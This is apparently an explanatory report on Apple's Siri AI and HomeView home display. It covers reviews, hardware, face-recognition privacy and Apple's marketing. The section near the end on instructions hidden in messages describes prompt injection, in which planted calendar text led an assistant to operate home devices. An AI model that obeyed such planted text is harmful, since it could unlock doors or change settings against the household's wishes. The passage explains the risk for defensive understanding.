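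*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) describes 14 real requests Pogue made over about a day that included a flight to a festival in Texas, and reports two clear failures. Siri AI gave him his flight time while he was packing and his hotel membership number while he stood at the reception desk. It found an email about his wife's festival registration. When he asked which barbecue restaurant they had visited on their last trip to Austin, it identified the restaurant from his photos. After dinner, he said "Send this to Nicki" while looking at a new picture, and Siri AI sent it to his wife. That request needed onscreen awareness to identify "this", personal context to identify Nicki, and an action in an app to send the picture.

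Siri AI first failed when Pogue asked for the photo of himself with Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive. It replied that it couldn't find any. Pogue had such a photo but had never labelled Cook's face in his library, which he thought might explain the miss. He then asked for photos of himself at Apple Park, the company's headquarters, and Siri AI found them at once. Pogue knew that the photo with Cook existed, but someone less sure would probably have believed the answer.

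The other failure happened when he asked for the closest food of any kind. Siri AI directed him to a Farmer's Fridge about 450 feet away, which turned out to be a vending machine inside a locked federal building. The location was accurate, but Siri AI did not take into account that a visitor could not get in.

The two failures in Pogue's 14 requests may not show how often the assistant usually fails, because he picked a hectic day to show its potential. He also doesn't say whether he checked every answer, such as the driving times for a trip to see his sons.

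Other experienced users mostly agreed with him. Jason Snell, who runs Six Colors, wrote that Siri AI "really works", though not perfectly. His main difficulty was remembering to use it, after years of training himself not to. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post from the summer, describes bugs in the test version but calls it far better than the old Siri and good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday questions. The post also says that dictation still felt behind. In Apple's own tests, graders preferred the new dictation by 44.7 percent to 17.6 percent, but those tests used AFM 3 Core Advanced, which many supported devices cannot run.

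The most relevant complaint for a home device came from Nick Heer of the blog Pixel Envy. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) called the assistant "really capable" but found it slower at a handful of simple tasks on the device. It took several seconds to pause some audio, which he thought should be instant, and he remembered the old Siri as at least a little faster.

Heer is one user and didn't time either version, but his complaint is plausible. The old Siri only had to match "pause" to a fixed intent, whereas the new one may put even a one-word command through the orchestrator and a language model. Joswiak said in June that Siri AI would get faster before its release, and it may have done so without matching the old Siri on the easiest requests. People are less patient when they want to stop the music or turn off the hall light than when Siri AI is searching through years of email,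 and those simple requests are the ones they make most often of a speaker.

Comparisons with other assistants were informal. In TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT*, a writer gave Siri AI five tasks that they normally gave to ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of OpenAI's chatbot, and it did better than they expected. One person's judgement of five tasks is not enough to rank the two assistants. A fair ranking would need many people to put the same questions to several assistants and score the answers without knowing which assistant gave them. Questions about personal data would still be hard to standardise, because each assistant can reach different parts of a person's messages, photos and apps.

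### Devices, languages and beta status

Siri AI was still in beta when Apple released the 27.2 updates on 26 October 2026. The beta had begun in September in English only. The updates added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026). Apple's US product page had not been updated by 21 November and still described Siri AI as available in English.

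Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max and all models from the iPhone 16 onwards. It also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip, the MacBook Neo and the Vision Pro. It works on the Apple Watch Series 9, Ultra 2, SE 3 and later models when an iPhone that supports Siri AI is nearby. HomeView also depends on a user's iPhone or iPad for personal context, which raises separate questions in a shared home.

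Some features have daily limits because they rely on large server models. According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), these include image generation, and most subscribers to iCloud+, the company's paid storage service, get higher limits. At release, Apple did not offer Siri AI in China, where the company was still working through regulatory requirements. iPhone and iPad users in the European Union still did not have it in late October because of a dispute over EU competition law, which also kept HomeView off the market there.

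## HomeView as announced on 13 October 2026

Apple announced HomeView in New York on the morning of Tuesday, 13 October 2026, a month after it released Siri AI for phones. John Ternus had been chief executive since September.

News outlets disagreed about whether Apple had held an event. Engadget's *Everything announced at Apple's 'Welcome Home' event* (Holt, 2026) described one, but MacRumors' *Welcome Home* (2026) said Apple "didn't hold an event today".

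People did gather to see the products. Apple had invited journalists and online creators to an "Experience" at 9 am in Tribeca, a neighbourhood in lower Manhattan, according to MacStories' *Apple Announces October 2026 Event* (2026). *LG Electronics emerges as Apple's home AI ally* (Nam, 2026) reported that executives from LG Electronics, which makes several of the accessories announced that day, attended a showing in Manhattan with Matthew Costello, an Apple vice president of hardware engineering. MacRumors presumably meant that Apple gave no keynote, the long presentation it streams to the public at WWDC. Its writers used the word "event" inconsistently, since another MacRumors article dated the same day mentioned Apple's "Welcome home" event.

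Everyone else learned about HomeView from press releases, a video and news coverage. MacDailyNews published *Apple unveils Apple HomeView* (2026), a reprint of the main release, at 9:02 am. Lovejoy (2026) wrote in *Apple's frenetic HomeView video showed the one use-case for this device* that the launch video was very different from Apple's usual ones.

Engadget published *Apple HomeView hands-on* (Steele, 2026) at 9:46 am, so Steele had probably seen the device before the announcement. AppleInsider's *Apple HomeView hands on* (2026) reports liking it "a lot" after an early look in New York, but still having unanswered questions. These were first impressions from a showing Apple had arranged, and nobody outside the company had yet reported living with a HomeView.

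### The screen, speakers and sensors

New Atlas' *Apple's HomeView wants to run your home* (2026) compares HomeView's floating screen to that of the iMac G4, a 2002 desktop computer with a domed base. It also compares the touchscreen to an iPad's and the speaker base to a HomePod.

The square screen measures 7 inches diagonally and has 1,088 by 1,088 pixels. Its brightness ranges from 0.3 to 500 nits. Apple says the upper limit keeps the picture clear in a sunlit room. The lower limit is for a bedside table, where a brighter screen could keep someone awake, and it is the dimmest setting on any Apple display so far, according to MacRumors' guide to HomeView. A light sensor adjusts the brightness automatically, and True Tone matches the screen's colours to the lighting in the room.

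A stainless steel hinge joins the screen to the domed base and lets the user tilt the screen to suit a low nightstand or a high kitchen counter. HomeView stands between 5.4 and 6.8 inches tall, depending on the angle. It weighs 2.1 pounds and works only while plugged in.

Two full-range drivers, the loudspeakers in the display, cover most of the sound. The base adds a downward-facing woofer for low notes and two passive radiators, which are diaphragms without motors that move with the air pressure inside the speaker and strengthen the bass. The radiators are "force-cancelling", so they push in opposite directions to keep the base from shaking. The chip also adjusts the loudness and bass for each volume level.

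Four microphones, on the front, back, left and right, pick up requests from across the room. They use beamforming, a technique that compares the sound reaching each microphone to focus on the direction of a voice. The 12-megapixel camera films video calls, using a feature called Center Stage to keep people in the picture as they move. It also helps HomeView recognise up to six members of the household.

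HomeView has an A18 processor, like the iPhone 16. MacRumors doesn't specify how much memory it has, which would help show how much of Siri AI's work HomeView can do without a server. The iPhone 16 can run only the smaller of Apple's two on-device language models, so HomeView may have the same limit. Apple's release is consistent with this, since users choose on a compatible iPhone or iPad how expressive Siri's voice sounds, and HomeView then uses that setting.

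HomeView also serves as a home hub. It has a Thread radio and a temperature and humidity sensor, which the owner can use in automations.

### The table and wall versions

Apple sells two versions of HomeView at $299 each. The table version comes in silver, starlight, rose pink and space gray, with a cable in the same colour and a 30-watt power adapter. The wall version comes only in silver and space gray, and includes no base, cable or adapter.

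Apple promises "rich audio" from the wall version too, but that version has only the display's two drivers and no woofer or radiators, so its bass is probably weaker.

Buyers of the wall version also need a mount. Schneider Home, a brand of the French company Schneider Electric, designed three for it:

- The USB-C mount costs $59.95.
- The AC mount, which an electrician connects to the house wiring, costs $79.95.
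- The Power over Ethernet mount, which draws its electricity from a network cable, will cost $129.95 and is due in early 2027.

The wall version costs $358.95 with the cheapest mount, not including the cable and adapter. This is more than the table version costs, and buyers get less hardware. Its advantage is that the control panel is less than 10 millimetres thick and takes up no space on a table. The security company ADT offers to install it.

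Apple began taking orders for HomeView on 13 October and started selling it on 13 November in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India and Singapore. Customers in South Africa could order through resellers. Apple left the European Union out of the launch.

MacRumors also reports that Apple is working on a more expensive model with a 9-inch screen and a robotic arm that can turn the screen full circle. The model could arrive in 2027 or 2028, but Apple has not announced it.

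### What appears on the screen

HomeView shows simple, easy-to-read information to people at a distance and adds detail as they come closer. It probably uses its camera to judge the distance, because MacRumors' list of its sensors does not include a separate distance sensor.

When nobody is using HomeView, it displays a "face", a full-screen design like those on an Apple Watch. Some faces show the time, the weather or a calendar. The Photos face turns the device into a picture frame, and relatives who live elsewhere can add pictures through a shared album. The Flow face responds to movement in the room with colours and light. A Snoopy face shows animations that change with the weather and the time of day.

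Two faces are more useful for controlling a home. Home Modular puts lights, thermostats, video and scenes on one screen, and Home Camera shows live pictures from up to nine cameras. A person can check who is at the door, or whether the garage light is on, without asking Siri or opening an app.

Besides the faces, each recognised user has a home screen with apps and widgets (small panels that show information from an app). The built-in apps include Music, Podcasts, FaceTime, Messages, Calendar, Reminders, Safari and Home. HomeView has no App Store. Apple's News, Audiobooks and TV apps need a connected iPhone. Other companies' audio and video apps do too, and those companies must first adapt them for HomeView.

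A user can find a recipe in Safari and tap "Start Cooking" to follow it one step at a time. Timers stay visible while another app is open. A user can also start a song, a call or a recipe on an iPhone and continue it on HomeView.

FaceTime, Apple's calling service, works for video and audio calls. Intercom sends spoken messages to other rooms. HomeView can play music in sync with HomePods and other compatible speakers around the house, and guests can send it audio from their own phones.

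### Functions that do not need Siri AI

Most of these functions do not depend on a language model. A user can tap the screen to switch off a light, start a timer, play an album, call a relative or view a camera feed. The faces also work without spoken requests, and an automation only has to follow a rule its owner has set. For example, HomeView could turn on a fan when its sensor measures a certain temperature.

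Some features do use AI, but a narrower kind that doesn't need to understand free-form speech. Center Stage has to find people in the camera's picture, and Sound Recognition has to distinguish a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm from other noises before it sends an alert. It is less clear whether the guided recipes use a language model. Many recipe websites already label their ingredients and steps for search engines, so Safari could build the list from those labels, but it may use a language model for pages without them.

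Siri AI is most useful for requests that buttons and fixed commands can't handle. Anyone in the room can ask it general questions or request music without knowing the title. Answers that draw on a person's messages or calendar require that person's iPhone or iPad to be nearby. Users can call Siri by voice or by swiping down from the top of the screen, and the conversation appears in the Siri app on their other devices.

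Paolo Pescatore, an analyst at PP Foresight, told Reuters that Apple needed to show that its AI was useful beyond basic voice commands, but that AI alone would not persuade households to buy more devices. BNN Bloomberg carried the Reuters report as *Apple unveils new smart home products, showcasing updated Siri AI* (2026).

### The LG and Schneider accessories

On the same day Apple announced the Apple Home Collection, a range of accessories that carry the LG and Schneider names. MacRumors lists these US prices:

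| Accessory | Price | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| LG Video Doorbell | $249.95 | One camera for visitors and another for packages |
| LG Indoor Cam | $199.95 | Tilts down to stop monitoring when someone comes home |
| LG Outdoor Cam | $299.95 | Colour picture in low light |
| LG Floodlight Cam | $399.95 | Two floodlights that switch on when something moves |
| LG Smart Deadbolt Lock | $349.95 | Unlocks as the owner approaches |
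| LG Thermostat | $199.95 | Can run heating and cooling when electricity is cheaper |
| Schneider Electric Thermostat | $199.95 | Works with temperature sensors in several rooms |
| Temperature and humidity sensor | $39.95 | Reports conditions in another room to a thermostat |

The lock uses Ultra Wideband, a short-range radio that measures distance precisely. As the owner walks up with a compatible iPhone or Apple Watch, the door unlocks without a tap. The owner can also enter a PIN or use a physical key. The lock detects whether the door is open and whether the bolt is out, so it can warn someone who has turned the bolt without closing the door.

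The indoor camera addresses a common objection to cameras in living rooms by tilting up when a user checks on the home and turning back down as soon as the first member of the household returns. People in the room can see which way it is pointing, which is easier to trust than a setting in an app. But the camera relies on the location of household members' phones, so it may not detect the return of someone who left their phone at work.

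All four LG cameras, including the doorbell, record video at up to 2.5K resolution, somewhat sharper than full HD. They can tell people, pets, vehicles and packages apart. These monitoring features require a home hub, and iCloud+ subscribers can view ten days of recorded events. On some iCloud+ plans, Apple Intelligence writes descriptions of the clips and lets users search them in ordinary language. If the Wi-Fi fails, the cameras keep recording to their own storage.

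A doorbell, a lock and a thermostat from the collection cost about $800 together, well over twice the $299 price of HomeView. The device doesn't require them and also works with existing HomeKit and Matter products, so a household that already owns some can buy HomeView alone.

### Who designed the accessories

Apple does not make these products, as TechRadar's *Apple Home is getting a new doorbell, cameras, and smart lock* pointed out. Apple's role in designing them is less clear. Costello said that "we designed every accessory to work seamlessly with Apple Home", while LG Electronics (2026) described its seven devices as "designed in collaboration with Apple". According to Nam, the two companies developed them together from the planning stage, which goes further than LG's earlier work adding Apple features to its televisions.

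It is unclear from these statements exactly which company did what. Apple's influence is easiest to see in the plain appearance and in the setup, which begins when the owner taps the accessory with an iPhone. The tap uses NFC, the short-range radio behind contactless payments. A leak that MacRumors reported four days before the launch suggested that owners could begin setup before the accessory had power. This is plausible because an NFC tag can draw the little power it needs from the phone. LG presumably contributed most of the camera and lock hardware, and Schneider presumably contributed its experience with heating and cooling.

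The companies also give different descriptions of how owners manage the products. Apple says that the products need no app or account besides Apple's, and that end-to-end encryption prevents Apple, LG and Schneider from reading the data in the Home app. Nam reports that the LG devices also work with ThinQ, LG's home platform, and that they automatically store their usage history in the cloud. Both descriptions can be correct, because Apple's promise covers only data in its Home app. The same protection may not apply in ThinQ if an owner also connects a camera or lock to it.

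Nam expected all seven LG devices to go on sale in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom by the end of 2026, but Apple said the first products would arrive in December and some only in early 2027. HomeView's first buyers therefore had to use it with accessories they already owned or could buy from other companies.

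## Face recognition and personal data in a shared home

HomeView has to identify who is in front of it because Apple wants it to give each member of the household their own calendar, messages and answers. An iPhone has one owner, so it can show messages and appointments to whoever unlocks it, but HomeView stands on a kitchen counter or hangs in a hallway, where the whole family and its visitors can see the screen.

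HomeView normally shows a household screen. Apple says that when it recognises someone's face, it switches to that person's home screen and opens their content in Messages, FaceTime, Calendar, Reminders and Find My, which shows where people and devices are. It can do this for up to six people. Charlton reported in *HomeView Touts These 5 Privacy Features* (2026) that shared photo albums and music stay available to everyone, including guests.

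### Enrolment and the second factor

The owner sets up HomeView with an iPhone and can then add other users, according to Moon's *Setting up an Apple HomeView is ridiculously easy thanks to your iPhone* (2026). Those users have to take part themselves. In *Jason Snell's HomeView Review* (2026), Gruber mentions getting his wife and son to complete the steps required before his test unit would recognise them.

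On launch day, Apple representatives told Gruber that each user must have a "registered personal device" as well as a matching face, according to *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026). The device must support Apple Intelligence and be on the home's Wi-Fi network, and its owner must have unlocked it recently. The same rule applies to voice recognition.

The regular iPhone 15 and older models therefore don't qualify (Blake, 2026, *Apple's New HomeView Needs an iPhone 15 Pro or Newer*). An Apple Watch doesn't qualify either, but a compatible iPad does.

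Apple needs this extra check because HomeView lacks Face ID, which unlocks most iPhones by projecting infrared dots onto a face and measuring its depth. HomeView has only its video-call camera, and Gruber pointed out that Apple doesn't let people unlock other products, such as the iPhone Duo, with a camera alone. The representatives answered that Apple presumes the home is a safe space and also requires the personal device. Gruber calls the phone a second factor, a separate proof of identity in addition to the first.

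### How face and voice divide the work

The best clues to how HomeView combines faces and voices come from before the launch. In August, MacRumors' *Home Hub Code Hints at Face-Based Profile Switching* (2026) published messages that the site had found in a Mac update. One was for a speaker the device could not identify, and read, "Please come in front of this device and ask again." Another also sent users to the camera if the device had not seen them "in a while".

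These messages suggest that a familiar voice is enough for a spoken request as long as the camera has seen that person lately, and that the device uses the camera in doubtful cases. This would suit a kitchen, where people often talk to a device with their backs to it. A voice is easy to record and play back, which is a good reason not to rely on voice alone indefinitely.

Users could also select their own profile in Control Center, a panel of quick settings. But another notice said the device would then have to verify their identity with its sensors, so tapping someone else's name would not open that person's messages. Apple may have changed the notices or the rules behind them before HomeView went on sale.

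### Where the face data goes

Apple published a technical post about the system's security around the time HomeView went on sale. Apple calls the background use of the camera and microphones "ambient sensing". *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the post's central rule that such sensing "must never record audio or video" or expose it to the rest of the operating system.

To enforce this, Apple processes the data in Secure Exclaves, isolated parts of the system that run under a separate operating system. *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the steps. When HomeView starts, the exclave that recognises people loads the household's face and voice models and a database of identities from the exclave that stores them. It then checks whether the camera and microphones have picked up an enrolled user. The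 main operating system receives only a simple result, such as that HomeView has recognised an enrolled user. The exclave then discards the raw pictures and sound.

HomeView's main software therefore receives the information that a parent is in the kitchen, but not the image it came from. Presumably the software then checks for the parent's phone and changes the screen.

The separation has to hold even if an attacker takes over the main operating system. A component called the Secure Page Table Monitor controls which parts of memory each program can reach. It has more authority than the core of the main operating system, so that system cannot grant itself access to an exclave. The exclaves also run on a microkernel, a small operating-system core that Apple adapted from the one protecting the most sensitive data on other devices. Apple audits every channel between the exclaves and the main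 system to limit what can pass through.

Apple states that neither it nor any app can access data inside an exclave, but this does not rule out face data leaving the device. If a family buys a second HomeView, for example, its members must either enrol again or have their face models copied to it, and an encrypted copy that Apple could not read would be consistent with the statement. The exclave does not keep the pictures from background sensing, so there are no stored pictures to copy.

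The exclaves protect only what the sensors pick up. A question about someone's calendar also involves the calendar data, which Siri AI may handle on the user's device or through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's protected server system. *The future of Siri*, a post on a cryptography blog, argues that even perfectly private processing is not enough once an assistant has to deal with the outside world. For example, an assistant that looks up restaurants near a user's four o'clock appointment has to send out some information about where the user will be.

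### The family in Apple's film

Apple introduced HomeView with a three-minute film about a suburban family getting ready for school and work. Lovejoy called it "frenetic". The family members make requests in quick succession. In *HomeView Thoughts and Observations* (2026), Gruber describes how they take turns with the device on their kitchen island, rotating it to face themselves. The father uses it to follow a French toast recipe. The mother then turns it towards her to check her calendar, although she knows he is cooking from it.

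The film shows Apple's idea that a family can pass one screen around and have each person's own information appear on it. This is a fairly easy case for the software, because turning the screen toward someone puts their face in the middle of the camera's picture and may move the previous person's face out of it.

An edited film can't show how long HomeView took to recognise the mother, how often it mistook one person for another, or whether the screen was live. Unlike Apple's Siri AI demonstrations in June, the HomeView film is an acted scene, and Gruber noticed some of the staging. At 49 seconds, the power cable runs into a hole in the middle of the kitchen island. Three seconds later, the camera has tilted up slightly and the hole is out of view. He called this "dishonest", since few people have such a hole in their worktop. The cable is unrelated to face recognition, but it shows that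 Apple arranged the scene to hide an inconvenience.

Gruber also wondered why the mother didn't just look at her iPhone. The rule about personal devices strengthens his question, because HomeView can show her calendar only if she has recently unlocked a phone or tablet somewhere in the house, and that device can show the same calendar. HomeView saves her from having to fetch the device, which is useful when her hands are wet but perhaps not worth $299.

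Taking turns also avoids the hardest case, in which two enrolled people stand in front of the screen together. HomeView could keep the first person's screen, switch to whoever is closer, or return to the household screen. Returning to the household screen would be safest for privacy but annoying for a couple planning their week. It is unclear from the film and the launch-day rules which it does.

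### Four people ask about the afternoon

Suppose that a mother, a father, their ten-year-old daughter and a visiting grandfather each ask HomeView, "What do I have on this afternoon?"

The mother has enrolled, and her iPhone 17 is on the home's Wi-Fi. She unlocked it ten minutes ago. HomeView recognises her, and Siri AI answers from her calendar. Because personal context includes Messages, it may also find a plan that isn't in her calendar, such as a friend's offer to pick her up at four. If she left the phone in a car outside Wi-Fi range, she gets no personal answer. If the phone has been charging untouched since last night, the outcome depends on what Apple means by "recently", because the launch-day rule did not specify a time limit.

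The father has an iPhone 14. Apple promises people without a newer device general knowledge, natural conversation and better music suggestions, but Siri won't be able to tell him what he has planned for the afternoon. The representatives told Gruber that face recognition also requires the newer device, and Blake too concludes that HomeView won't recognise people like him. Apple's launch release is a little confusing on this point because it first describes HomeView as recognising users by their faces and opening their Calendar, and mentions the newer iPhone only when it turns to Siri AI's personal context. A reader could conclude that the father can at least tap his own calendar on the screen. With a compatible iPad, he could use both face recognition and personal context.

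As Apple explained it, the rule for the daughter depends on her device, not her age. If she has enrolled with a recent iPad of her own, she should get the same kind of answer as her mother. If she has an old iPhone or no device, she is in her father's position. Sharing an iPad under her mother's account presumably doesn't help, because the calendar on it is her mother's. Gruber's son shows that an owner's child can enrol, but Gruber doesn't give his age. The device rule also doesn't specify whether there is a minimum age or whether a parent has to approve.

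The grandfather has not enrolled, so he gets no personal answers, even if he carries the latest iPhone. In the August code, the reply to someone in his position began, "Sorry, I'm not sure who you are." He can still ask Siri AI when the museum closes.

His request is harder to interpret if the mother is standing beside him. The camera detects an enrolled face and the microphones pick up an unknown voice, so "I" could refer to either of them. If HomeView relies on the face, it reads her appointments to him. The message about not knowing "who's speaking" suggests that Apple meant HomeView to consider the voice, which would protect her, but it doesn't establish which signal takes priority when the two conflict.

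### Mistaken identity

An ordinary camera takes flat pictures, so someone might try to fool it with a photograph. HomeView looks for such attempts and, after three, asks the user to unlock their iPhone, according to Blake's *Apple HomeView Anti-Spoofing Lockout Explained* (2026). Apple is also developing longer lockouts of up to eight hours, similar to those on an iPhone after too many wrong passcodes. Chawake (2026), in *HomeView anti-spoofing gives face fakers just three strikes*, hoped the limit would stop siblings from spying on each other.

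The second factor does little against siblings, because the phone shows only that its owner is probably at home, not that the owner is at the screen. If a girl is upstairs with her recently unlocked phone on the home Wi-Fi, her brother can hold her picture up to HomeView and only the anti-spoofing software can stop him. That software may not help at all against an identical twin, whose face is real. A burglar or a curious visitor would have more difficulty, at least when the family is out and has its phones with it.

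Apple's assumption that the home is safe is reasonable for many families, but less so in a flat shared by near-strangers or where one partner is trying to control the other. Messages and Find My are among the apps that open after a match, so a false match could reveal a private conversation or someone's location. People in such homes would do better not to enrol, and they lose little because they can still use their phones.

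### Private answers in a room full of people

Even when recognition correctly controls who can ask for personal information, other people in the room can hear the spoken answer. If the mother asks about her afternoon while the grandfather is at the table, Siri AI may announce her doctor's appointment to both of them, even if it has identified her correctly. Apple can't keep its promise that personal content "stays private from others" in this situation as long as the device speaks aloud.

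Users seem to have one broad control over Siri's use of their personal data. According to another message in the August code, people had to turn on Personal Content under their names in the Settings app before Siri could help with certain requests. If the finished product includes that setting, a cautious user can leave it off and still ask about the weather, but will lose most of what distinguishes Siri AI from an assistant that has no information about them.

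The screen poses a smaller privacy problem. The simpler display for people further away makes a calendar harder to read from the sofa, but it won't stop someone from reading over the user's shoulder. Privacy also depends heavily on how quickly the household screen returns after someone walks away partway through a message.

### Children, guests and consent

Adults have a clear chance to refuse, because enrolling requires them to take part and to have their own device. A young child's agreement means less, and a parent will usually decide for them. The child then grows up with a camera in the kitchen that recognises their face.

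Guests don't enrol, so HomeView stores no model of their faces. But it has to examine a visitor's face in some way to tell that the visitor isn't one of the family. Apple says this happens inside an exclave, which discards the picture. That is a strong protection against misuse of the picture, but it doesn't amount to consent, and most guests will not know that their faces were examined.

One MacRumors reader who commented on the August code wanted guests and children to be able to control the lights without an iPhone or a face scan, but accepted that calendars should be personal. Apple appears to make a similar distinction, since its list of personal content consists of messages, calls, appointments, reminders and locations.

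Apple's software for other home cameras gives visitors less say. Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, an older set of instructions for those cameras, describes how an owner can pick an unidentified person from recent pictures, add a name or a label such as "Mail Carrier", and choose to be alerted whenever a camera sees that person again. The visitor plays no part in this and may never find out about it. HomeView recognises only people who have registered a device, so an owner can't enrol the mail carrier this way.

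### State biometric laws

Some US states regulate the collection of faces and voices as biometric data. The best-known law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires a company to inform people in writing and get their written consent before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so total damages can be large for a mass-market product.

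Before the launch, a commentary on Forkast warned that Apple was heading for the same legal trouble as Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest over features that recognise familiar faces. The commentary is a weak source, and its comparison fits only in part, because HomeView's users enrol themselves, while a doorbell camera films whoever comes to the door and its owner can label them.

Apple also has a useful precedent in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), in which an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim under the state's law over Face ID and Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader. The court reasoned that users chose to turn these features on and that the data stayed on their own devices under their control, so Apple neither possessed nor collected it. Apple can make much the same argument about HomeView's six enrolled users because of the device's exclaves. Guests are a harder case because they didn't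 choose to turn on face recognition and don't own the device. Apple could reply that it never receives a guest's picture and that HomeView doesn't keep it. That reply seems fairly strong, but the Illinois court was not considering a camera that examines everyone who walks past.

### A camera that is always present

HomeView has a light that turns on when its camera is in full use but stays off during background sensing, so the camera may be on even when the light is off. Qureshi (2026) explains in *How Apple's HomeView Keeps Your Camera and Mic Data Private* that a light that was always on would not show people whether the device was checking for a familiar face or filming them.

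When someone starts a video call, the main operating system needs the full camera image. A separate controller releases the image only after confirming that the light is on and has been visible for long enough. The controller operates the light directly and makes sure it is bright enough to see. Malicious software in the main system should therefore be unable to film the kitchen with the light off, which is a much better guarantee than an app-controlled light would provide.

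All of this is Apple's account of its own design. It is detailed enough for security researchers to know what to attack, but a family has no practical way to check it and must decide whether to trust Apple.

Apple may be planning to use the camera for home security as well as for calls and recognition. On 9 November, four days before HomeView went on sale, Morgan (2026) reported in *Your Apple HomeView could be used as a security camera* that newly discovered code pointed to this feature and accompanying privacy protections. Apple had not announced the feature, and companies often change or drop features after adding code for them.

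Using HomeView as a security camera would be a considerable change, because background sensing depends on discarding the picture, while a security camera must send or store it to be useful. Under the design Apple has described, HomeView would have to release the full camera feed and turn on the light. The light would warn people in the room that the camera was in use, but it would also alert a burglar.

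Apple already has most of the other parts, because its Home app supports security cameras. The iOS 27 update added 4K streaming, which is much sharper than full HD, according to iDrop News' *Apple Intelligence Wakes HomeKit Secure Video from Its Timeline Nightmare* (2026). MacRumors' *iOS 27 Home App* gives "a person walked through the room" and "two people were in the room" as examples of the app's written descriptions. In a shared home, one partner could learn from such a description that the other had company.

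Unlike the LG Indoor Cam, HomeView has no motor to turn its camera away when someone comes home. Its owner can tilt the table version by hand, and the wall version faces straight into the room. If Apple releases the feature, people at home will have to rely on the light and on settings that someone else in the household may control.

### Instructions hidden in messages

The exclaves do not protect against prompt injection, an attack carried out through text. A language model processes its user's request and the contents of a message in much the same way, so it can treat a sentence that a stranger wrote as an instruction from its owner. In 2025 researchers showed that text planted in a calendar invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in a home after the user asked about their schedule. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about such attacks, had warned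 that March that Apple's planned Siri features were "the worst possible combination", because they brought together private data, the power to act and messages from untrusted strangers. HomeView adds lights, thermostats and possibly a front-door lock to what the assistant can control. Siri AI can take only the actions that apps offer, but this is a partial safeguard, since unlocking a door may be one of them. Asking the user to confirm anything risky would help more, but would make the assistant slower to use. Face recognition would not prevent an attack like the one on Gemini, because the person asking about the schedule really is the calendar's owner.

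## Apple's case that Siri AI is for everyday people

Two days after Apple announced HomeView, TIME published a profile of Ternus, the new chief executive. In it, Joswiak, the head of marketing, contrasted Apple's AI with the kind that impresses a "lunatic fringe". Apple's executives had been making the same argument more politely since June, saying that most people want help with ordinary tasks and that Apple builds for them.

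### The remark in TIME

Andrew R. Chow wrote TIME's profile, *John Ternus Is Engineering a New Era for Apple* (2026), for the magazine's list of the year's best inventions. The list included the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, and Ternus appeared on that edition's cover, according to MacRumors' *Apple CEO John Ternus Featured on TIME Magazine Cover* (2026).

*Here’s to the Normal Ones* (Heer, 2026) reprints the passage. Chow writes that Ternus and other executives "aren't concerned", and that they say they are building a "modest but personalized and privacy-preserving form of AI". They believe it will help ordinary people rather than "merely dazzling Silicon Valley's 'lunatic fringe'". Only the phrase "lunatic fringe" is Joswiak's. The passage omits the question that prompted it, but "aren't concerned" suggests that Chow had asked about Apple's position in the AI race. Joswiak also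 said in the interview that Apple Intelligence was meant for "everyday people", according to MacRumors' *Greg Joswiak Says Apple Isn't Focused on Making AI for 'Lunatic Fringe'* (2026).

Chow describes the fringe as people in Silicon Valley who are dazzled by AI, so Joswiak was probably talking about AI's keenest users, not the companies that build it or the people who fear it. AppleInsider's *Joswiak* (2026) gives two rival chatbots, Claude and Grok, as examples of what this group praises. The passage in TIME names no products, so the examples may be AppleInsider's own. AppleInsider's headline applies the remark to Siri AI, while MacRumors applies it to Apple Intelligence as a whole.

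Ternus also told Chow that even if other companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he expects users to want to talk to it on Apple devices. That may be true, but it would be a reason to buy an iPhone even if Siri AI were poor.

In late October, Ternus returned to the subject with Steven Levy of Wired. *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI* (Blake, 2026) reports that he rejected both the idea that Apple was hopelessly behind and the idea that it was cleverly sitting out the spending on the most advanced models. "We don't want to ship AI for AI's sake," he said. He added that if Apple does its job well, people won't have to think about whether AI or ordinary software did something for them.

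### The June interviews

Ternus had borrowed the line about "AI's sake" from Federighi. In the keynote on 8 June, Federighi accused unnamed companies of "pursuing AI for the sake of AI" without clear regard for people, according to WNYC's *Hey, Siri*. Joswiak repeated the line in an interview that month and said Apple asks "how does AI make everything better". AppleInsider illustrates the idea with a button in Messages that adds an event to the user's calendar, so the user doesn't have to start a conversation with a chatbot. *Talking tech* (2026), a summary of another interview from that week, reports that Joswiak wanted AI to be invisible and personal.

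On the day of the keynote, Federighi also told reporters that Apple did not see Siri as a separate chatbot. He called it an "integral but conversational tool" that people use in the moment (Spoonauer, 2026, *Apple insists new Siri AI isn't a chatbot*). The distinction is less clear on the phone, because Siri AI has its own app and can hold a long conversation. Pogue, who tested the assistant all summer, uses the app mainly as a log of past requests, which is closer to Federighi's description. Others could use the app much as they use ChatGPT.

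Federighi and Joswiak made the fullest version of the argument in a joint interview with Laurie Segall for her podcast *Mostly Human*. Federighi said it was reasonable for people to be uneasy about how fast AI was changing things, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak talk Siri AI and more*. Chow also placed Joswiak's October remark in the context of a "populist AI backlash." So Apple's pitch addresses at least two groups: people who find chatbots too much trouble and people who distrust the whole industry.

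For the second group, Federighi's main argument was privacy. He told Segall that people struggle to distinguish what their iPhone knows from what Apple knows, and that "Apple doesn't get to know any of this stuff", as MacRumors (2026) quotes him. He also said that a user's data "stays on your phone". That is too simple, because harder requests can send some of it to Private Cloud Compute servers, although these are designed to keep Apple from seeing it.

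### Companionship, flattery and engagement

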